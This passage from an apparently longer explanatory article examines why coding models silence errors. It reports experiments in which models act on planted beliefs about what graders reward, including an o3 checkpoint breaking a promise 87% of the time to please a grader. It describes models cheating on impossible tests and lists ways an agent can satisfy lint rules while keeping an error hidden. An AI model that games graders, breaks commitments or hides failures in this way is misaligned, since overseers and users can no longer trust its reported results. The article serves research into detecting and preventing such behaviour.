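The researchers give exact figures for another style choice, between list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) and explicit loops. The difference in rates, averaged over the three authorities set against the grader, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

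| Model | How it learned the grader's preference | Try/except result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | invented documents | large gap for the grader, much larger than in the original |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | invented documents | larger gap than in the original on short tasks |
| Both versions of Kimi K2.5, on a task with a promise to keep | invented documents | almost no try/except, whatever the documents said |
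| o3, early and late checkpoints | statement in the prompt | both moved towards the grader's preference |
| o3, four checkpoints | invented documents | reported only as part of an average over three styles |

On the promise task, Kimi K2.5 may have ignored the documents because it rarely recalled them. Only about 1% of its reasoning traces on that task mentioned what it had read about error handling.

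The gpt-oss-120b results show that beliefs about the grader at least partly influenced that model's error handling, since a pure habit would not respond to a planted belief. Training on hackable tests seems to have increased that influence. The documents never mentioned the hacks, so the model had apparently learned something broader than editing test files.

### Four stages of o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. European law served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. The third style was the choice between single and double quotation marks.

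Four authorities form six pairs. Højmark and colleagues needed a fine-tuned model for each pair in each of three styles and two directions, which made 36 models per checkpoint and 144 across the four checkpoints. In each set of 36, twelve models concerned try/except, and six of those involved the grader.

They ran these models on 14 coding tests. Four of the tests covered, respectively, short Python tasks, programming exercises in an agentic environment, coding combined with an ethical dilemma, and coding after a promise not to use a certain tool. Each of the other ten combined a small programming job with a conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. They scored only the style of the code for this measure.

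The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the tests and the three styles, grew between the early and late checkpoints. The pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew, where 0.5 means no evidence either way.

| Test | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
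| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence was weak on the agentic exercises, which most resemble a coding agent's ordinary work. The researchers suggest that these exercises may prompt less reward-seeking, or that the models recalled the documents less often during them.

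The probabilities also look more certain than they should. They account for the limited number of programs but not for variation between fine-tuned models, since each rate comes from only one. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of documents, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents.

These averages do not show whether the try/except gap grew. An average of 1.5 could come from a gap of 1.5 for every style, or from 2.25 for two styles and zero for try/except. In gpt-oss-120b, the grader's margins over the different authorities followed a similar pattern in all three styles, with correlations of at least 0.90. But each correlation uses only three points, and the check did not include o3 or measure change over training.

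A simpler version of the experiment put the grader's preference in the prompt. Both the early and the late checkpoint moved towards it for every style, so o3's error handling responded to what the model read about the grader. But this time the average gap in rates did not consistently grow from the early checkpoint to the late one. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap rose from 56 to 69 percentage points against users but fell from 50 to 48 against the leadership. In the other two positions in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

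Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint more often suspected it was being tested, which made its choices harder to interpret. They trust the results from the planted beliefs more, partly because those match their expectation that reward-seeking grows with training. The two sets of results disagree, so the trend remains somewhat uncertain.

Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints recalled the documents more often. On the ten conflict tasks, the share of the longest reasoning traces that mentioned the planted preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. The average gap still grew when the researchers kept only programs whose reasoning had recalled a preference correctly. This is weak evidence, though, because the filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's programs on those ten tasks.

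The growth was clearest in the promise task, where the model could finish the job only by using a tool it had just promised not to use. When the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped those preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. A model that satisfies a grader by breaking a promise might also do so by hiding an error, but the experiment did not test that.

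### From a planted belief to real handlers

Beliefs about graders can explain needless handlers only if a model believes that graders reward such handlers and acts on that belief. The experiment tests only whether a model acts on the belief. Its documents were deliberately false, and the researchers present no evidence that any real grader prefers try/except or that an unmodified model believes that graders do.

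One of the researchers' control measurements gives some evidence against the idea that o3's training created the try/except habit. Before any models read the documents, the researchers counted how often each checkpoint used try/except on the short tasks. All four rates were similar and near the maximum, so the rate seems to have changed little over the run. But the earliest checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning, the short tasks offer few real failures to handle, and a rate that starts near the maximum cannot rise much.

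The style in the experiment is also narrower than a catch-all handler, because Højmark and colleagues defined it as catching specific exceptions and returning a fallback. A sample document, written as a company style guide, gives `except Exception` followed by `return None` as an example of what to avoid. A model that followed this document would write narrower handlers than those in the commits that Liu and colleagues counted.

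The researchers chose the styles as neutral, with no correct answer. That is reasonable for quotation marks, but even a narrow handler can silence an error. In the euro example, the defensive function above would again produce the wrong total of 150, while the other would stop and report the missing currency. A model that writes what it thinks the grader likes may therefore harm the user.

### How a habit spreads without a belief

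*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy simulation to show how training can spread a trait that doesn't affect the reward. Each action had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a separate trait. Training made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

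Training can reinforce needless handlers without the model having any belief about the grader. Suppose four of eight programs pass their tests, and three of the passing programs contain a needless handler but only one of the failing ones does. With rewards of 1 and 0, each passing program has an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1. The programs with handlers then have a total advantage of 3 − 1 = +2, and those without have −2, so training reinforces the handlers even if removing them would not change any test result.

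Planting a belief about graders in a model could help show whether it adds needless handlers to please the grader or by reflex. If the model read documents saying that graders prefer code that fails fast and then stopped adding the handlers, its beliefs about graders would be controlling the habit. If it recalled the documents but kept adding the handlers, the habit would probably be a learned reflex.

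### Does varied training favour handlers?

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

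A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. In the model, each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The intuition is that thinking about what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while a skill specific to one environment helps only there.

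A strategy can work in many environments without being reward-seeking, though. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

Catch-all handling also carries over from task to task, since the same few lines fit around almost any code, though it has no use in tasks without code. Its effect on the score depends on the grader. For example, it raises the score under *CodeRL*'s rule but lowers it if a test expects an exception.

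Suppose a model trains in ten coding environments. Adding a handler raises the average reward by 0.3 in each of three environments, changes nothing in six, and lowers it by 0.5 in the one whose grader checks for an exception. Always adding a handler gains 3 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. A model that works out what each grader rewards, and adds a handler only where it raises the reward, gains 0.9. If all ten environments penalized crashes in the same way, so that a handler added 0.3 in each, both strategies would gain 3.0. Always adding a handler would then be easier to learn because the model wouldn't have to work out what the grader rewards.

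On this reasoning, varied training would favour catch-all handlers only if enough graders reward them, and it would favour reward-seeking more. It could also weaken the habit of adding them if more environments tested for exceptions. With three such environments instead of one, and four in which the handler makes no difference, a model that always added a handler would lose 0.6, while a reward-seeking model would still gain 0.9.

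## Making silence visible: instructions, lint rules and deliberate faults

The owner of a project can't repair the graders that trained a commercial model, but can instruct an agent not to hide errors, can run linters on its changes, and can introduce faults deliberately to see whether the program reports them. A good fault injection test takes much longer to write than an instruction, which takes a minute, but it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

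### Asking the agent not to hide errors

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt for that older coding model which tells the agent to pass errors on or report them, and not to add broad try/catch blocks or "success-shaped fallbacks". The prompt also tells the agent not to return early on invalid input without logging or a notification, and to avoid needless type escapes such as `as any`. If the agent gets stuck, it may end by explaining what blocks it and asking a question. This option probably matters, since GPT-5 cheated far less on ImpossibleBench when it could ask for human help.

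Anthropic has published a similar instruction for Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, as reproduced in an online prompt library, tells the model not to add "error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen" and to check data only where it enters the system, for example from users or outside services. In the euro example, the exchange rates come from a file, so the agent would check them in the loader and add no check to the later lookup. If a rate were still missing, the program would stop with an error.

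To follow this instruction, the agent has to know what can't happen, and an agent that sees only one function often doesn't know this. Asking for a thorough review can also undermine the instruction. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. An agent that acts on every finding then adds defensive code and tests for impossible cases.

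Users also write their own instructions. *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* includes one that its author gives most coding agents, which is to fail early and visibly when a key assumption breaks and never to return an invalid default after an error. None of these sources measures how much its wording changes what agents write.

Project owners seldom write down the rules that would matter most here. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects and found agent instruction files in 26.3% of them. These files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, hold standing rules for every task. Nearly half of the projects that had them included a rule about writing tests. Of the files with such a rule, 4.9% prohibited weakening a test to make it pass, or well under 1% of all the projects.

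### Do agents obey?

The nearest measurement concerns logging, which can make a handled error visible to whoever maintains the program. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) studied 4,550 pull requests by agents in 81 projects and report that agents failed to comply with logging requests 67% of the time. The researchers found logging instructions for only 61 of the pull requests. The 67% comes from the 15 where the instruction was in the issue that described the task, and agents did not comply in 10 of those. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 88%.

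The other 46 instructions were in the projects' instruction files. Of the 36 that asked for logging, agents followed 3. Ouatiti and colleagues point out that some agents may never have received the file. Some changes may also have included no code that a standing rule to log errors applied to. Agents complied with all 10 instructions to remove debugging output, perhaps because they had added none.

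More specific instructions did not clearly help. Agents followed 3 of the 11 issue instructions that named a file, logging level or framework, and 2 of the 4 vaguer ones. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging, usually without a review comment, so an owner who reads only the review discussions would underestimate the problem.

Newer agents may follow instructions better. OpenAI's Codex program adds AGENTS.md files to the conversation automatically, and OpenAI says it trained the model to follow them closely. But Anthropic warns that Claude ignores rules when the file is too long. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 100 popular projects' files, 42 exceeded the paper's 200-line limit and 62 repeated rules that linters or formatters already enforced. The paper recommends leaving those rules to the tools, which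 would make room for instructions that no linter can check, such as what to do when an exchange rate is missing.

Anthropic also removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, this caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Newer models may need fewer reminders, but an evaluation that only checks whether tests pass would not detect an increase in swallowed exceptions.

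Anthropic calls such instruction files "advisory" and recommends hooks for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, for instance after every edit. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* says that an agent fixing code must not be able to weaken the check on that code, and suggests a hook that blocks edits to test files during a repair. The same kind of hook could protect the linter's settings.

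Another hook can stop the agent from finishing until a check passes, though Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row. An unlimited block would push an agent that can't pass the check honestly towards cheating, much as the contradictory tests in ImpossibleBench did. The override is therefore sensible, as long as someone learns that the check never passed.

### Lint rules and ways around them

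Linters can flag many common ways of silencing an error. They match patterns in the code but have no information about what the program should do, so an agent can usually remove the pattern and keep the error hidden.

| Rule | What it detects | How an agent can satisfy it without a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Blind handler | a handler for `Exception`, or for no named exception | name `KeyError` and still skip the order |
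| Empty handler | a handler that contains only `pass` or `continue` | return a default value instead |
| Unused suppression | a comment that no longer hides a warning | suppress a warning that is still there |
| Unexplained suppression | a comment without a reason or an error code | add the code and any short text |
| Limit on suppressions | more suppressions than before the change | delete an old comment to make room for a new one |

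The euro function's handler, `except Exception: continue`, breaks the first two rules. If the agent changes `Exception` to `KeyError`, Ruff's default versions of both rules stop reporting it, and the total is still 150. The change helps a little because a misspelled variable name now causes a visible crash, but the original fault, the missing exchange rate, stays hidden. The agent could also write `rates.get(currency, 0.0)`, which has no handler, so neither rule reports it.

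Mypy, Ruff and ESLint can all report unused suppressions, including comments left behind after a repair. These reports also make a limit on suppressions harder to evade. Hu and colleagues found that about half of the suppressions in ten Python projects hid no warnings. If 80 of a project's 160 suppressions are useless, an agent could replace them with 80 that hide real warnings without raising the count. The owner can remove this slack by deleting the useless ones before setting the limit. The limit should also count whole-file suppressions separately, since one of them can replace dozens of single-line comments.

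A required explanation gives a reviewer a claim to check, though it doesn't show that the suppression is justified. A reviewer can easily verify "Library has no type information", while "not needed" suggests that nobody investigated.

Security tools can lose warnings in the same way. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source AI security scanners. In two of them, suppression comments could hide findings without any mention in the report, though in one this could happen only in an optional mode. If the report included a count of hidden findings, readers would at least know when a clean report was incomplete.

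### Running the checks again without suppressions

A grader can run a checker with suppression comments switched off. Ruff and ESLint have options for this, and for other tools the grader can delete the comments from a copy of the code. It should also run this check on the code as it was before the agent's change and compare the results, because most projects already contain legitimate suppressions.

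*OmniCode*, a benchmark for coding agents, already compares warnings before and after a change. Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, give an agent about nine linter warnings from one file, let it edit the code, and run the linter again on the whole project. If all the project's tests pass, the score is

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{resolved} - \text{new}}{\text{original}},\ 0\right)$$

If any test fails, the score is 0. On the Python tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed 96.2% of the original warnings but scored 57.0%. Part of the gap comes from new warnings, since it added roughly one for every three original ones, and most of the rest probably comes from edits that broke a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed fewer of the original warnings, 71.6%, but scored higher, at 61.2%.

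The formula doesn't distinguish a repair from a suppression if the linter applies suppression comments. An agent that put a suppression comment on each of nine lines would have resolved nine warnings, added none and broken no tests, for a score of 1. With the comments disabled, that agent would score 0, and one that repaired seven warnings and suppressed two would score 7/9, or about 0.78.

Switching off the comments does not expose a swallowed exception, a fallback or the type `any`, because none of these needs a comment.

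### Breaking something on purpose

*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026), the most thorough recent example of fault injection, tests whether programs leave data in a correct state after a crash. Ten models wrote 9,100 solutions to 24 ordinary tasks, such as refunding an order or sending queued emails. The researchers interrupted each working solution just before it changed a database or file or sent an email, then ran it again as an operator would.

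A program might refund 50 euros by adding the amount to the customer's credit and then marking the order as refunded. If it crashes between the two steps, the order still looks unrefunded, and a second run may pay the customer again. A database transaction prevents this by saving a group of changes together or not at all. Python's `sqlite3` library opens a transaction automatically by default, but many programs use autocommit mode, which saves each change immediately.

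The researchers tested every solution in both modes. Of the database programs that never left data half-updated in the default mode, 54% left it half-updated in autocommit mode. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The programs that failed in autocommit mode had passed in the default mode only because the library protected them. A clean exchange-rate file similarly protects the silenced versions of the euro function.

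This experiment supports the method but provides little evidence about swallowed exceptions. It used two kinds of crash: a soft crash raises the error that a failed database or file operation would raise, which the program can catch, and a hard crash ends the process. The two kinds led to different verdicts for only five solutions, so error handling hardly affected the results. Mahmud and colleagues judged the state of the data, not whether the program reported the failure. A grader could test for silence by using the same soft crashes and also requiring the program to raise an error, exit with a nonzero status or record the failure where its owner will see it.

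The study also tested instructions in the prompt. Asking for data to stay consistent after a crash and for a second run to be safe cut the share of unsafe programs in the default mode by 21 percentage points for the four models accessed through an API and by 14 for the six smaller models that the researchers ran themselves. The sentence "This code will run in production" cut it by 9 points for the first group and had no effect on the second. Naming the failure seems to help. By analogy, "report a missing exchange rate" may work better than "write robust code", which could lead a model to add more handlers.

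Strong models also needed little detail to repair a fault. The API models fixed between 85% and 98% of unsafe programs in one attempt when told that testing had found a problem. Across all ten models, telling them exactly which crash had caused the failure raised the success rate by only 3.2 points. The smaller models fixed at most about half, and between 13% and 34% of their repairs introduced a new kind of failure.

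Agents are much worse at finding such faults without a test or a report. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Active-SWE, a benchmark that gives an agent a list of files containing at least one known bug, which the agent has to find and fix. One of the bug types is the "silent exception", which the paper defines as handling that "masks, swallows, fails to log, or fails to propagate an error".

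The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fixed all the known bugs in 20.0% of the 400 tasks. On a smaller set, it succeeded in 59% of cases with a human-written bug report and in 26% without one. Models did better on the broader category of exception faults than on some others, but the benchmark gives no separate rate for silent exceptions. Success also fell when there was more code to read, with GLM-5.2 solving 15.0% of a sample of tasks when it reviewed only the relevant files and 2.5% when it had to review all the source files. Asking an agent to look for swallowed exceptions is therefore a weak substitute for a test that exposes them.

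### Which tests reward only the repair

A fault injection test for the euro function can go further than the stray space and delete the pound's rate altogether:

```python
def test_missing_rate_is_reported():
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        total_in_euros([(80, "GBP")], {"EUR": 1.0})
```

The table shows the results of this test and four others on the original code, the repair and the three silenced versions from the first example. It also includes two mixed versions, in which the agent strips the space and also adds something unnecessary. The clean-exit test and the test for 250 both use the file with the stray space.

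| Version | Clean exit | Type check | Hidden test: 250 | Type check without suppressions | Deleted rate causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Space stripped | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Catch-all handler | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Lookup with suppression comment | fails | passes | fails | fails | passes |
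| Lookup with fallback of zero | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Space stripped, plus catch-all handler | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Space stripped, plus suppressed lookup | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The ordinary type check accepts every version. The hidden test for 250 rejects the three silenced versions but accepts both mixed ones. A grader that requires 250, a clean type check without suppressions and an error for the deleted rate accepts only the plain repair. If the grader omits any of these requirements, at least one other version also passes.

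In this table, the grader could require a clean exit on the original file instead of an output of 250 and give the same result. That is useful when nobody has calculated the correct output, though it would let through a program that misread the pound's rate as 1.22.

The deleted-rate test can also be made stricter by requiring the error message to contain "GBP". The suppressed lookup passes the current test because multiplying by an empty value happens to cause a crash. The message from that crash doesn't include the currency code, so the stricter test would catch this version without a type check. The type check is still worth running because it covers lines that no test reaches.

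In training, the deleted-rate test would discourage needless handlers. Suppose two of eight attempts strip the space, two strip it and add a catch-all handler, and four only silence the error. With the hidden test for 250 alone, the first four attempts each get a group-relative advantage of +1, so training reinforces the needless handlers along with the repairs. Adding the deleted-rate test gives the two plain repairs +1.73 each and the six attempts that hide the missing rate −0.58 each.

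All this assumes the agent can't change the tests. If the agent's task is to write tests, the grader can run them on programs with known faults. Sonwane and colleagues accept a test only if it passes on the correct program and fails on several plausible but wrong ones. This requirement lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on C++ tasks from 43.8% to 25.0%, and Qwen3-32B's from 22.7% to 4.5%.

### False alarms, slower grading and needless crashes

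A grader that rejects every new suppression would often be wrong, since about four in five of the CodeCureAgent suppressions that a researcher read hid false alarms. It would also train agents to change correct code until the linter stopped flagging it. Sending new suppressions to a reviewer is safer, as is rejecting only those for rules the project's owner has found reliable.

Fault injection can also raise false alarms. The test for the deleted rate fails any program that doesn't stop, even if the shop wants it to skip the orders it can't convert and list them. The test's writer has to decide from the specification how the program should make the failure visible. No published study appears to have measured how often such tests, or the lint rules for handlers, reject legitimate error handling in agents' code.

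Testing many faults is slow. Mahmud and colleagues ran 202,401 crash scenarios for 9,100 solutions, or about 22 per solution, and each scenario required a second run after the crash. At that rate, a group of eight training attempts would need nearly 180 scenarios. A grader could avoid most of this work by checking the output first and injecting faults only into programs that got it right. If two of the eight did, about 44 scenarios would remain. The tests also have to be repeatable. Some solutions used the clock to create labels that were meant to be unique, so the result depended on whether the second run started within the same second. The researchers fixed this by giving every run a simulated clock.

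A stricter grader also leaves more groups without reward. Suppose a model repairs the fault in 30% of its attempts but adds a needless handler to nine out of ten repairs. If the grader only runs the test for 250, about 94% of groups of eight contain at least one passing attempt. If it also requires an error for the deleted rate, about 22% do. Giving half a point to repairs with a needless handler would preserve more of the training signal. In the group of eight above, the plain repairs would then get an advantage of +1.51 and the repairs with handlers +0.30. Training would still slightly reinforce the handlers at first, but their advantage would turn negative as plain repairs became more common.

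An agent could also learn to write programs that always raise an error. Suppose a grader has one test of normal operation and five that inject faults, and the score is the share of tests passed. A program that always raises an error passes the five fault tests and scores 0.83, while the version with the fallback passes only the normal test and scores 0.17. To prevent this, the grader can withhold credit for the fault tests unless the program also passes every test of normal operation, as *OmniCode* gives no credit for removing warnings if a test fails.

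Tests of normal operation have to include unusual but valid input. If a shop has no orders one month, the correct total is 0. A program that requires at least one order would crash, even though it would pass the deleted-rate test and the test for 250. For a program that must keep running, the test should check that it both reports the error and recovers. A tester could make one request to a web server fail, then check that the error appears in the log and that the next visitor still gets a page. A server without an outer catch-all handler might well fail this test.
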